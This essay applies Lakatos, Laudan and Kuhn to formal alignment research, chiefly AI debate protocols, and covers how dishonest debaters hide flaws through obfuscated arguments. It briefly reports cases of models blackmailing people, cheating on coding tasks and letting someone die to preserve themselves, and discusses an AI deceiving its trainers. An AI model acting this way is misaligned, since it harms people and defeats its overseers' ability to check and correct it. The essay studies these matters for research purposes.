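# Judging alignment's formal research programmes with Lakatos, Laudan and Kuhn

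## Formal alignment research and the question of how to judge it

AI alignment is research on getting AI systems to do what people want. Much of it is experimental. Researchers train a model, look at how it behaves and change the training. A smaller part is mathematical. Researchers write down a definition or model of some piece of the problem, such as what it would mean for a machine to defer to a person, and prove things about it. Such a definition or model is called a *formalism*.

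Alignment researchers disagree about which formalisms are making progress. Philosophers of science have argued for decades over the very similar question of how to tell whether research is making progress while it is still going on. Thomas Kuhn, Imre Lakatos and Larry Laudan each gave an answer specific enough to try out on alignment.

A small example shows what a formalism involves. Goodhart's law, which takes its name from the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking the thing it measures once people push hard on it. To turn this into mathematics, let $U$ be the true value of an option and $V$ its score on the measure. Suppose that the score is the true value plus an error, $V = U + X$, that $U$ and $X$ are independent, and that both follow bell curves centred on zero with variances $\sigma_U^2$ and $\sigma_X^2$. Then the average true value of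 an option with score $v$ is

$$E[U \mid V = v] = \frac{\sigma_U^2}{\sigma_U^2 + \sigma_X^2}\, v.$$

If true value and error have equal variance, an option that scores 10 is worth 5 on average, and the shortfall grows as one selects for higher scores. Nobody disputes the algebra, but it is much less clear that the model fits an AI system. The model assumes that people want one fixed thing, though their wants change, and that extreme errors are rare. If extreme errors are instead far more common than extreme true values, the average worth of the top-scoring options can fall back towards zero. Both results are correct, but a developer cannot determine by proof which one applies to a particular system.

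### Four cases

*Debate* is a proposal for supervising AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, suggested in 2018 that two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. The proposal uses complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, to show that if both sides argue as well as possible, a judge with limited time can settle far harder questions than the judge could alone.

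*Agent foundations* is a line of research that grew up around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Its researchers want a mathematical account of what an agent is. They want it to cover agents that are part of the world they reason about, and agents that must assign probabilities to mathematical statements they have not had time to prove.

The *shutdown problem* is how to design an agent that lets people switch it off, does nothing to cause its own shutdown, and is still useful while it runs. It is hard because an agent will usually achieve less of its goal if people switch it off. Researchers state the desired behaviour as formal conditions and ask which of them a single agent can satisfy together.

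*Assistance games* model a person and a machine as two players who share the goal of satisfying the person's preferences. Only the person knows those preferences, so the machine has to learn them from what the person does. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the basic version in 2016.

### Who needs a verdict, and why the usual tests fall short

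A funder with a fixed budget may have to choose between a group that proves theorems about debate and one that proves theorems about shutdown, usually before either has a usable result. A doctoral student who picks one of these topics commits several years to it. Reviewers for journals and conferences can check a proof line by line, but editors also ask them whether the result matters, and checking the proof doesn't help them answer that.

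Engineers settle questions of this kind by building the thing and seeing how it breaks. But alignment formalisms often concern systems more capable than any that exist, or systems with a structure that today's models may not have, such as an agent that maximises one fixed utility function. Researchers do run experiments on current language models, including some on debate, but they disagree about how much the results show. At one extreme, people expect a method that works on present systems to keep working on stronger ones; at the other, people think success now is next to no evidence that it will. Some also fear that the first serious failure of a very capable system would leave no chance of the second attempt that trial and error requires.

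Proof is the usual test in mathematics, but a formalism can pass it and still be worthless for alignment. The Goodhart formula above would stay true even if no AI system ever met its assumptions. The funder needs to judge whether a whole line of work is improving while its final application is still out of reach, and neither kind of test lets her do that.

### From Popper to Laudan

The modern discussion of such judgements starts with the Viennese philosopher Karl Popper. Popper (1957), in *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, traced his criterion back to 1919, when he was comparing Einstein's theory of gravitation with the psychological theories of Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler. Followers of Freud and Adler found confirmation everywhere. Popper once described to Adler a case that did not look Adlerian to him, and Adler, who had never seen the child, immediately explained it in terms of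 inferiority feelings. Einstein's theory made a risky prediction that stars close to the sun in the sky would appear slightly out of place. Astronomers could check this during an eclipse, and if the shift had been absent, the theory would have been refuted. Popper concluded that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would refute it, a criterion known as *falsifiability*. He added that people can always save a refuted theory by adding an extra assumption, but that doing so lowers its scientific standing.

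This criterion is awkward to apply to a theorem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper classed logic as non-science, together with metaphysics and psychoanalysis, though he allowed that unscientific theories can be enlightening. No observation could refute a pure theorem about idealised agents. An experimenter could refute the further claim that some real system satisfies the theorem's assumptions, but researchers working on a formalism may leave that claim vague for years.

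Kuhn, a physicist turned historian of science, thought that Popper had misdescribed what scientists do, because most of them, most of the time, are not trying to overthrow accepted theories. In *The Route to Normal Science*, the second chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) defined *normal science* as "research firmly based upon one or more past scientific achievements" that a community accepts as its foundation for a time. He called such an achievement a *paradigm* if it drew a lasting group of adherents away from competing approaches and left them plenty of problems to work on.

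Kuhn's example was electricity. In the first half of the eighteenth century there were nearly as many views of its nature as there were important experimenters. Then Benjamin Franklin's theory made sense of the Leyden jar, a device for storing charge, and later researchers could take the fundamentals for granted and get on with detailed work. Franklin could never explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other, but Kuhn argued that a paradigm only has to look better than its competitors and need not explain everything.

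Kuhn disagreed with Popper about how scientists should treat awkward observations. Every theory faces them all the time, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality* summarises his position, scientists who kept attacking the foundations of their own field would destroy it. As a result, normal science can extend a paradigm but, Kuhn argued, cannot correct it. Awkward results pile up until there is a crisis, and a new paradigm replaces the old one. Kuhn held that no rule dictates the choice of paradigm, and that scientists make it by trained judgement, partly about which paradigm promises more interesting work.

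Lakatos, who worked in Popper's department at the London School of Economics, disliked both positions. He thought Popper's criterion was too strict because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains, it would count sensible scientists as irrational. Astronomers knew for decades that Newton's mechanics could not explain a shift in Mercury's orbit, but they kept Newton's theory until Einstein offered something better. Copernicus published in 1543, and his opponents could fairly object that if the earth moves, the nearer stars should appear to shift over the year. No one detected that shift until 1838. Popper granted that in practice a single contrary observation never settles the matter, so the complaint applies most strongly to the simple version of his view. Lakatos also thought that Kuhn had replaced rationality with "mob rule".

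In 1970, Lakatos argued for judging *research programmes* rather than individual theories. A research programme is a series of theories that share a core that their supporters refuse to give up while they revise the assumptions around it. He judged a programme by whether these revisions lead to successful predictions that nobody else was making.

Laudan opened *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) by claiming that no existing methodology fitted actual science. He gave no special credit for new predictions and had no strong objection to patching a theory to fit a known fact, which removes most of Lakatos's test. He agreed with Kuhn that science is a matter of solving problems, but he wanted a single measure of both progress and rationality, whereas Kuhn had left the choice between paradigms to judgement. Noretta Koertge, commenting on the book (Koertge, in *In Praise of Truth and Substantive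 Rationality*), described it as an attempt to explain what scientific progress is and what makes the growth of science rational. For Laudan, a choice is rational if it favours the work that makes the most progress, and progress means solving more problems, and more important ones. Some of those problems are conceptual, such as a contradiction inside a theory. This matters for alignment because contradictions turn up in formal work long before any experiment is run.

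Most philosophers accepted the case against Popper's account and against the logical empiricists, who had tried to reduce scientific reasoning to formal rules, but they were much less impressed by the replacements that Kuhn, Lakatos and Laudan offered. One reason concerns the way all three appealed to history. Laudan, for example, checked his theory against seven judgements that he took to be obvious, such as that by 1800 it was rational to accept Newton's mechanics and reject Aristotle's. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality* objects that many theories of rationality would fit seven data points, including some that nobody would want. Alignment has no settled disputes of this kind to check a method against, so anyone who applies these accounts to it is trusting that what held for astronomy and mechanics also holds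 for a young, half-mathematical field. Laudan did, however, mean his theory to cover every kind of intellectual work, including philosophy.

### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

Laudan also distinguished *accepting* a theory, which means treating it as true or as reliable enough to build on, from *pursuing* it, which means only judging it worth working on. Almost all philosophers of science now use this distinction in some form. In Niels Bohr's early model of the atom, for example, electrons circled the nucleus without losing energy, although the physics he relied on elsewhere in the theory implied that a circling charge must radiate. Nobody should have accepted the model as it stood, since inconsistent claims cannot all be true. Yet Lakatos, writing before Laudan drew the distinction, argued that Bohr was right to keep working on the model and set the contradiction aside for the time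 being.

Arguments about formalisms often shift between grounds for accepting a formalism and grounds for pursuing it. A company that wanted to use debate to check answers it could not check any other way would need grounds for acceptance. A funder deciding on a two-year grant needs only grounds for pursuit, so "this would never work on a real system" may be a good objection to the company's plan but a weak one to the grant.

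Philosophers dispute the grounds for pursuing a research tradition. Laudan advised accepting the tradition that has solved the most problems and pursuing the one that is currently solving them fastest. *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (von Eckardt, 1990) criticised the advice about pursuit with cognitive science in mind, at a time when philosophers were arguing over whether that field was worth pursuing. The paper is one of the closer precedents for asking the same question about alignment.

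### What makes a verdict clear

To be useful to a funder, these accounts should give clearer verdicts than she could reach by instinct. Clarity here means four things. No single philosopher proposed all four, but each addresses a known complaint about the accounts above or meets a demand made by one of their proponents.

A clear verdict is *definite*, meaning that the method ends in an answer. The answer may be a matter of degree, as long as somebody says what degree. Lakatos is vulnerable here because he gave no way to measure a programme's decline and no point at which the decline becomes fatal.

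It is *shared*, in that competent judges who read the same work reach the same answer. Laudan's critics doubted that his method could achieve this, because it relies on counting problems. If one judge counts the motion of the planets as one problem and another counts it as eight, they may reach different verdicts.

A useful verdict on a research programme is *lasting*, though not permanent. Popper compared the way scientists accept an observation to a jury's verdict, which is reached by rules but can still be overturned by a court. But a verdict that flips every year with no new result to explain the change is no use for planning. Lakatos's account also has this problem, as he knew, because he held that a declining programme can always recover and that people can judge fairly only with hindsight.

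A good assessment is also open about what would overturn it. Popper insisted that scientists agree "beforehand" on which observations would count as a refutation. Likewise, a reviewer who calls a line of work stagnant should be able to name the result that would change her mind.

A clear verdict can still be wrong. A funder who rejected every mathematical proposal on principle would be definite, consistent over the years, and in perfect agreement with anyone who had the same policy. Of the four marks, the funder would lack only openness.

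The report first applies Lakatos's test to debate, where predictions can be checked against experiments, and then to agent foundations, a harder case for a test built around prediction. It next applies Laudan's counting of problems to the shutdown problem, and Kuhn's criteria for choosing between theories to assistance games. It then examines whether the methods agree with one another, whether their verdicts hold up over time, and how they compare with informal scoring, in which a funder rates proposals by overall impression or against a list of criteria drawn up for the occasion. Very few people have published an appraisal of an alignment formalism by any of these methods, so most of the verdicts are reconstructions. Verdicts that a published author has already reached are attributed to that author.

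## Lakatos's test: does each revision predict something new?

Lakatos thought that every theory faces an "ocean of anomalies" from the start, so he didn't think a programme's failures showed much about how well it was doing. He looked at how its supporters responded to them. A good repair removes the anomaly and also leads researchers to a fact they had no other reason to expect.

### The procedure

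The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier twice tried to reconcile a planet's orbit with Newton's theory by proposing an unseen body. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path the theory predicted. Le Verrier kept Newton's laws, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where it must be. In 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune close to that spot. In 1859 he proposed another unseen body, inside Mercury's orbit, to explain why Mercury also strayed from its predicted path. Astronomers searched for it for decades and never found it.

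Newton's laws of motion and gravitation were the *hard core* of the programme, the part astronomers agreed not to give up. The list of bodies in the solar system belonged to the *protective belt*, the assumptions they were willing to change. The programme's *positive heuristic*, its guidance for research, included the advice to look for another body when a planet departs from its predicted orbit.

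A reviewer can treat any programme the same way in three steps:

1. Write down the hard core, the protective belt, the positive heuristic and the rival programmes.
2. List the programme's versions in order.
3. For each revision, name the anomaly that forced it, say what it newly predicted, and check whether the prediction came true.

A revision is *theoretically progressive* if the new version predicts something that the old one did not, while keeping what the old one got right. It is *empirically progressive* if at least some of those predictions come true. A programme is *degenerating* if its revisions' new predictions all fail, or if its revisions predict nothing new and only explain what people already knew. According to *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (Branahl, 2024), Lakatos wanted every revision to add content but wanted experiments to confirm it only now and then. He set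 no time limit, and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend thought this made the test empty.

### Which facts count as new

At first Lakatos counted a fact as novel if nobody knew it when the theory appeared, or if rival theories made it look improbable or impossible. Neptune easily qualifies. But on a strict reading of this definition, Einstein's theory of gravitation gets no credit for explaining Mercury's orbit, though physicists regarded this as one of its great successes. The point of the orbit nearest the sun moves each century by 43 arcseconds more than Newton's theory can explain, and astronomers had known of the discrepancy for over fifty years when Einstein accounted for it in 1915.

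Elie Zahar, who worked with Lakatos at the London School of Economics, proposed an amendment in 1973, which Lakatos adopted. Under it, a fact is novel for a theory if the theorist did not use it to build the theory, however long other people have known it. Einstein's equations contain no constant that he adjusted to fit Mercury, so the 43 arcseconds count as novel. The case is not perfectly clean, because Einstein and his friend Michele Besso had tried an earlier version of the theory on Mercury in 1913 and got about 18 arcseconds. So Einstein had Mercury in mind while he developed the theory, even if he did not use it to build the final equations.

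Zahar's version suits alignment better, because researchers often design a new protocol to defeat a trick they already know about. Defeating that trick doesn't count as a novel success, so the protocol would have to get something else right.

### A third verdict

Branahl argues that Lakatos's two verdicts leave a gap. In some programmes, researchers produce plenty of theory but, for reasons outside their control, cannot run the experiments that would test it. His main examples come from fundamental physics. He calls such programmes *stagnant*, without implying blame. He places a programme's quality and its level of experimental activity on separate scales, so stagnation is not a midpoint between progress and decline. When there is almost no experimental activity, nobody can judge the programme's quality.

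A programme is stagnant only when the experiments needed to test it are out of reach. If experimenters have plenty of data and the theorists can't explain it, Branahl says that the theory is failing and people should change it or drop it. A reviewer therefore has to ask why a prediction is untested. If an experiment is possible and nobody has run it, the programme doesn't qualify for the milder verdict of stagnation.

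### Debate in 2018

Nobody seems to have published an appraisal of AI safety via debate that follows these steps, so the description of its hard core below and the verdict are reconstructions.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) treat the argument between the two AIs as a zero-sum game. Each agent states an answer to a question, they take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. Both agents train by playing against copies of themselves. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can settle whether this holds in a given setting.

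On a moderate reading, the hard core is that people can judge small, concrete points reliably enough, and that two AIs with opposed interests can reduce a hard question to such points in a way that favours the honest one. The protective belt covers how much computing power each debater has, how steady human judgement is, the rules for taking turns, and which questions are suitable. The positive heuristic is to look for a way that a liar could win, change the rules so that the honest side can beat it with a practical amount of computation, and prove that the change works. The main rivals are having people judge answers unaided, mathematical proof protocols that need only one AI, and *consultancy*, in which one AI argues for an answer while the judge asks questions.

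To see what debate could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If $H$ answers a question $q$ alone, it can handle the class of problems called P. If an AI may supply a supporting statement $x$ for $H$ to check, the class grows to NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check. With an opponent who replies $y$, the first debater wins if

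$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q, x, y) = 1,$$

that is, if there is some statement to which no reply is good enough. More turns add more alternations of "there is" and "for all". When the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the class becomes PSPACE, which contains every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the solution takes.

For example, suppose Alice claims to know how many primes lie below $2^{100}$. She also has to say how many lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is false too. Bob points to that half, and Alice splits it again. After a hundred splits they disagree about a single number, so the judge only has to do a little arithmetic and test that number for primality.

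The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge applies $H$ without mistakes. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE.

Their experiment was much smaller. They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and trained a judge to recognise a digit from a few pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 48.2% with four. Then two debaters who could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. Accuracy rose to 88.9% with six pixels and 85.2% with four, partly because the judge now had to choose between two digits instead of ten. In a harder version, the lying debater did not have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge picked any wrong one. Accuracy was then 74.4% with six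 pixels and 59.7% with four, still better than with random pixels. The debaters were search programs with full access to the judge, so the experiment shows the effect of near-perfect play but leaves open whether training would produce it.

### Obfuscated arguments and the repairs

Debates between humans soon revealed ways for dishonest debaters to win, such as using an ambiguous term and deciding later what it had meant. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes work that led to *cross-examination*, in which a debater can question a separate copy of the opponent that has not seen the rest of the debate. A dishonest debater then has to settle the details early or risk having its copies contradict each other.

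The same line of work uncovered a worse problem, which the researchers named *obfuscated arguments*. A dishonest debater can build a long argument in which one step is wrong and neither side can tell which. For example, a quick test can show that the product of two enormous primes is not itself prime. The dishonest debater says that it is, divides the range of possible factors into intervals, and claims that each interval contains none. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to find out which, and the security of RSA encryption depends on nobody being able to do that. A judge who checks one interval will probably find no factor and miss the lie. In debates over physics problems, people arguing for wrong answers could often build such arguments.

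This anomaly is close to the hard core, because here lying is easier than refuting a lie. Supporters of debate kept the central claim and changed the rules and assumptions around it, as Lakatos would expect.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) required the honest debater to win with a realistic amount of computing. In its simplest protocol with cross-examination, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a task of $T$ steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to about $T \log T$, and the number of human judgements stays fixed as $T$ grows. The honest debater wins even if the liar has unlimited computing power.

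That result assumes that people always answer the same question in the same way. To allow for judges whose answers vary, Brown-Cohen and colleagues added the condition that a small change of $\delta$ in the probability of each human answer changes the probability of the final answer by no more than $K\delta$. The protocol then needs on the order of $K^2$ human judgements, so it saves effort only when $K$ is much smaller than the square root of $T$. The constants are also large. Whenever Bob challenges a step, the printed protocol has the judge take $192\,d^2 \log 100$ samples, with $d = 150K$, or about twenty million even at $K = 1$. Proofs of this kind are about growth rates, and a tuned version might need far fewer samples.

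Three more assumptions matter in practice. The debaters must be able to predict human judgement very accurately, people must not be systematically wrong, and the full argument must be short enough to write out and clear enough for a patient person to check in full. The 2018 theorem covered arguments far too long for anyone to write down, so the 2023 version has more realistic debaters but a much narrower scope.

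Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) tried to recover some of that reach in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true, and doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice picks a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down in turn. In the last round a human judges a small claim. Alice's first reward depends on how closely her first answer agrees with Bob's initial estimate. After that she earns points only by correctly predicting the direction of his errors.

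Suppose Alice hides one false claim among ten, and neither she nor Bob can find it. Bob gives each claim a one-in-ten chance of being false. Whichever claim Alice picks, Bob is probably off by only 0.1. If she does the same one level down, he is off by about 0.01, so hiding the flaw gains her almost nothing.

The protocol assumes *stability*, which means that if each smaller claim has at most an $\varepsilon$ chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a $\rho\varepsilon$ chance of being wrong, for some modest number $\rho$. If two thirds of the studies on a drug say that it works, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be mistaken before the majority disappeared, which gives $\rho = 4$. A long mathematical proof is much less stable, because a single bad step ruins it. Alice must also be able to answer every smaller claim. If these conditions nearly always hold and training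 reaches the right equilibrium, Alice's answers are correct with probability above $1 - 5\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now an error level that the designer chooses. The protocol rejects her argument when the conditions fail, even if the argument is correct.

The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but its procedure for constructing one needs access to the right answers, so nobody could run it. The computation he needs also grows with $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of claims at each level. That factor is about a billion at $q = 10$, but the protocol improves on ordinary recursive debate mainly when $q$ is well above $\rho$. In the July 2026 version, Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that the main theorem of an earlier preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability, and that three of them found and fixed the error.

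Work in 2026 has mostly measured and criticised the programme. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how much of a debate the judge has to read. For a problem that a circuit of $s$ logical operations can solve, the judge never needs to inspect more than $\log_2 s + 3$ bits, so a circuit of about a million operations needs 23. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) adds a protocol in the same framework that treats human judgement as a black box, which the judge consults as rarely as possible. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that theorists should put learning at the centre. This criticism is fair, because the earlier theorems establish that a good strategy exists or describe an equilibrium but do not show that training will reach either.

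The strongest rival, also from 2026, uses one prover instead of debate's two. The usual argument for two starts from classical complexity theory, where a single untrusted prover can convince a weak checker of anything in PSPACE. That theorem fails when the computation has to consult a black box such as human judgement, but the version for debate still holds. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that one prover is enough if the computation is *robust*, meaning that its result stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers are wrong. In one of its protocols, if the result stays the same despite errors in 1% of the answers, the checker needs to look up on the order of a hundred of them.

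Chen and colleagues also object that debate needs two AIs of equal ability, one of which is truthful. Only the 2018 version needs equal ability; in the 2023 version, the liar may be far stronger. Truthfulness is a more serious worry, because the theorems show that honesty would be rewarded, but a developer still has to train a system that learns this. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge an earlier proof that no single-prover protocol can handle every computation that consults a black box. The 2023 debate protocol can handle fragile computations as long as human answers are consistent, so the single-prover rival does not cover everything that debate does.

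### Experiments with human and AI judges

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues at New York University had people judge hard reading-comprehension questions without seeing the passage, while debaters who had read it quoted from it. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the consultancy errors to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters on similar questions. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, against 60% for a naive baseline, and weaker models acting as judges reached 76%, against 48%.

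Khan's group also found that judges became more accurate when the researchers selected debaters for being persuasive. This is the best example of a novel prediction in the record. Someone who worries about persuasive AI would expect judges to do worse, whereas the 2018 proposal implies that strong play on both sides helps judges reach the truth. Nobody knew the result in 2018 or used it to design the game, so it counts as novel under both Lakatos's original definition and Zahar's.

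Other results are less favourable to debate. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) confirmed that debate beats consultancy when the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. But debate clearly beat a judge answering alone only when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, and elsewhere the results were mixed. This is a problem for debate's supporters, because withholding a text is a stand-in for the case they care about, in which the debaters reason better than the judge.

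*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and had them judge factual claims. The correlation between their verdicts and the truth was 0.41 after debates and 0.20 after consultancies, but 0.41 is still much too low for a safety measure. Debate helped the mainstream group most.

Two experiments reached different conclusions about whether debate helps AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports 200 debates of three turns a side, in which one debater defended a true statement and the other a false one. Human judges corrected their judgments, but weaker AI models did not. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate worked better than consultancy or grading the answer alone. The disagreement matters because Irving and colleagues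 planned to save human time by training a model to imitate the human judge, and they assumed that this model could be weaker than the debaters. If weak models don't learn from debates, that part of the protective belt will have to change.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) gives some direct support to the claim that lying is harder. It found that models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, although this helps the judge only if those beliefs are true. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* summarises a study of four oversight games, which found that debate did best for a given skill gap between overseer and AI, and that every method did worse as the gap grew. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company running such protocols in production.

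### A provisional verdict

| Version | Trouble that prompted it | New prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate game, 2018 | None (starting point) | Strong debaters help a weak judge find the truth | Mostly favourable when the judge lacks a text; mixed otherwise |
| Cross-examination, 2020 | Liars exploited ambiguous terms | Copies of a liar, questioned separately, will contradict each other | Human debates, which also exposed obfuscated arguments |
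| Doubly-efficient debate, 2023 | The honest side might need impossible amounts of computing | An honest debater of ordinary power beats an unlimited liar | Proof only |
| Prover-estimator debate, 2025 | Writing out whole arguments is costly, and breaking them up lets liars hide flaws | Hiding a flaw earns little even if nobody can find it | Proof only, after a correction |
| Query complexity, 2026 | None; theorists had not measured the judge's workload | The judge needs to read only a tiny part of the debate | Proof only |

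The programme looks theoretically progressive, because each revision since 2020 covers a case that its predecessor could not, but each also gives something up. The 2023 protocol loses arguments that are too long to write out, and the 2025 protocol loses unstable ones. Lakatos wanted a new version to keep the successes of the old, and by that standard these revisions are trade-offs. The $K$ condition of 2023, the stability condition of 2025 and the robustness that Chen and colleagues require all exclude arguments in which small errors pile up. Since several groups have met the same obstacle, they may have found a real limit on what people can check, which would itself be a discovery.

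The favourable experimental evidence supports the 2018 idea that two strong debaters beat one strong adviser, but it doesn't test what the later protocols added. An obvious prediction of prover-estimator debate is that, on questions where obfuscation is possible, liars should do much worse in a pair of models trained under its rules than in a pair trained under ordinary recursive debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the features of their protocol that such an experiment should include and leave the experiment to future work.

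Debate is therefore theoretically progressive, and its first version was also empirically progressive, but its later versions are untested. Calling those later versions stagnant would be too generous, since researchers already train language models to debate and nothing outside their control prevents the test. It would count heavily against the programme if obfuscating liars kept winning under the new rules on questions that met the stability condition, or if several more years passed in which each new theorem added a condition and nobody tried any of them on a model.

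### Redrawing the hard core

This verdict depends on what the reviewer counts as the hard core, which the researchers never specified. A strict reviewer could say the core of the 2018 proposal was that an honest debater can always find the flaw in a lie and point to it. On that reading, obfuscated arguments refuted the core in 2020, and prover-estimator debate, in which Bob need not find any flaw, belongs to a new programme that started in 2025. The good experiments would then belong to the old programme, which has no future, and the new one would have the interesting theorems but no experimental results yet.

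A generous reviewer could take the core to be only that a weak judge can supervise a strong AI by questioning it under well-chosen rules. The single-prover protocols of Chen and colleagues would then count as a success for the programme instead of a rival to it, and its theoretical record would look stronger. But consultancy is also a way of questioning an AI, so it would fall inside the programme too. The finding that debate beats consultancy would show only that one of the programme's methods does better than another, not that the programme does better than a rival. The wide core would also make the programme very hard to refute, because almost any failure could be met by changing the rules.

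Both readings are defensible. A funder can make the choice of core less arbitrary by asking researchers to name, before the next result comes in, the finding that would make them abandon the programme, and by treating whatever they refuse to give up as the core. One point in favour of the middle reading is that it matches what researchers did after 2020. They dropped assumptions about computing power and changed who has to find the flaw, but kept two opposed AIs and a human who judges small points.

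### Are arguments about AI risk testable at all?

Some critics would say that the field doesn't deserve this much care, because the fears behind alignment research make no predictions. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made this complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published on the website of their company, Mechanize. They were criticising *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The book argues that present training methods would give a very capable AI goals foreign to ours, and that the AI would kill everyone while pursuing them.

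Barnett and colleagues say that a theory of deep learning should predict something about the models we have, not only about a superintelligence that doesn't exist, and that a theory that makes no such predictions is "functionally unfalsifiable". Yudkowsky and Soares do offer examples, including models that blackmail people, cheat on coding tasks and, in a test scenario, choose to let someone die to ensure their own survival. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this behaviour is recognisably human, and so fits a theory of "human drives" better than one of alien drives. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated neither language models nor how easily developers would make them friendly, and declare each new finding compatible with what they had always said.

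That last charge is almost exactly Lakatos's description of a degenerating programme. But his test changes what the two sides have to show, because an observation that both theories predict counts for neither. For example, Steve Omohundro argued in 2008, long before today's chatbots, that an AI with almost any goal would have a reason to protect itself, so the prediction was made in advance. But a model that has learned to imitate human writing might protect itself too, because people do. Separating the theories would require systems trained on little human text, or behaviour that serves an AI's goal and that no person would think of.

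When the essay was republished on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter argued that there are good reasons to expect the dangerous behaviour only in very capable systems, and that reasoning about such systems is still evidence. If a person can think of a way to deceive the trainers, the commenter reasoned, a future model could too. The commenter also complained that when researchers do produce the behaviour in today's models, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial. Another reader thought the argument about alien goals was irrelevant, since a single superintelligent human with ordinary selfish wishes would be dangerous enough.

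The second reply seems right, and it weakens the essay's main argument about the examples. If human-like drives are enough for disaster, showing that the bad behaviour is human is not very comforting. The first reply only explains why the evidence might be missing. In Branahl's terms, it would make the theory stagnant at best, and we have no reason to think a stagnant theory true, or even promising, just because nobody can test it yet.

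Barnett and colleagues would not concede even that, because they expect AI to pass through many intermediate stages in which it can resist people in some situations but not others, leaving time to notice problems and fix them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sharp transition, after which a failed attempt can't be repeated. Their disagreement about evidence stems largely from this difference, since the theory can be tested in time only if the dangerous behaviour appears in systems that people can still control.

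Debate is in a better position because its claims are about models that exist. A funder could accept everything in the essay and still pay for the experiment on prover-estimator debate, since hard-to-check answers are a problem whether or not the AI giving them has alien goals.

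## Lakatos's test for programmes that make no predictions

The test by novel predictions suits debate because researchers can train two models to argue and see which one wins. A theorem about an idealised reasoner makes no prediction that an experiment could check, so by that test agent foundations would have been degenerating from the start. So would most of pure mathematics, which is a good reason to want a different test. Lakatos proposed one in 1968, two years before his main account of research programmes, while criticising a programme in logic that was never meant to make predictions.

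In *Changes in the problem of inductive logic* (1978), a reprint of that essay, Lakatos described how researchers in a busy programme can lose sight of their original problem. They always have dozens of technical puzzles to solve, some of which exist only because of the programme. They may become so absorbed in these that they stop asking how much of the original problem they have solved, or which basic positions they gave up along the way. He did not object to changing the problem, since people often solve a different problem from the one they started with. He called the change a progressive *problem-shift* if the new problem was more interesting than the old one, and a degenerating one if it was less so. In the worst case, researchers work only on problems they have created themselves.

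### Carnap's inductive logic

Lakatos was writing about Rudolf Carnap, a leading logical empiricist. With deductive logic, we can check whether premises guarantee a conclusion. Carnap wanted an inductive logic that would measure how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, as a number between 0 and 1.

Take the simplest case, in which each thing either has a certain property or lacks it. Suppose we have seen $n$ swans, all white. Under the measure that Carnap favoured in 1950, the probability that the next $N$ swans are all white is

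$$\frac{n+1}{n+N+1}.$$

After a thousand white swans, the next one is almost certain to be white. The next thousand have about an even chance of all being white, and the next million have a chance of about one in a thousand. The probability that the next $N$ swans are all white falls towards zero as $N$ grows, so in an infinite universe the law that all swans are white has probability zero, however many white swans we have seen.

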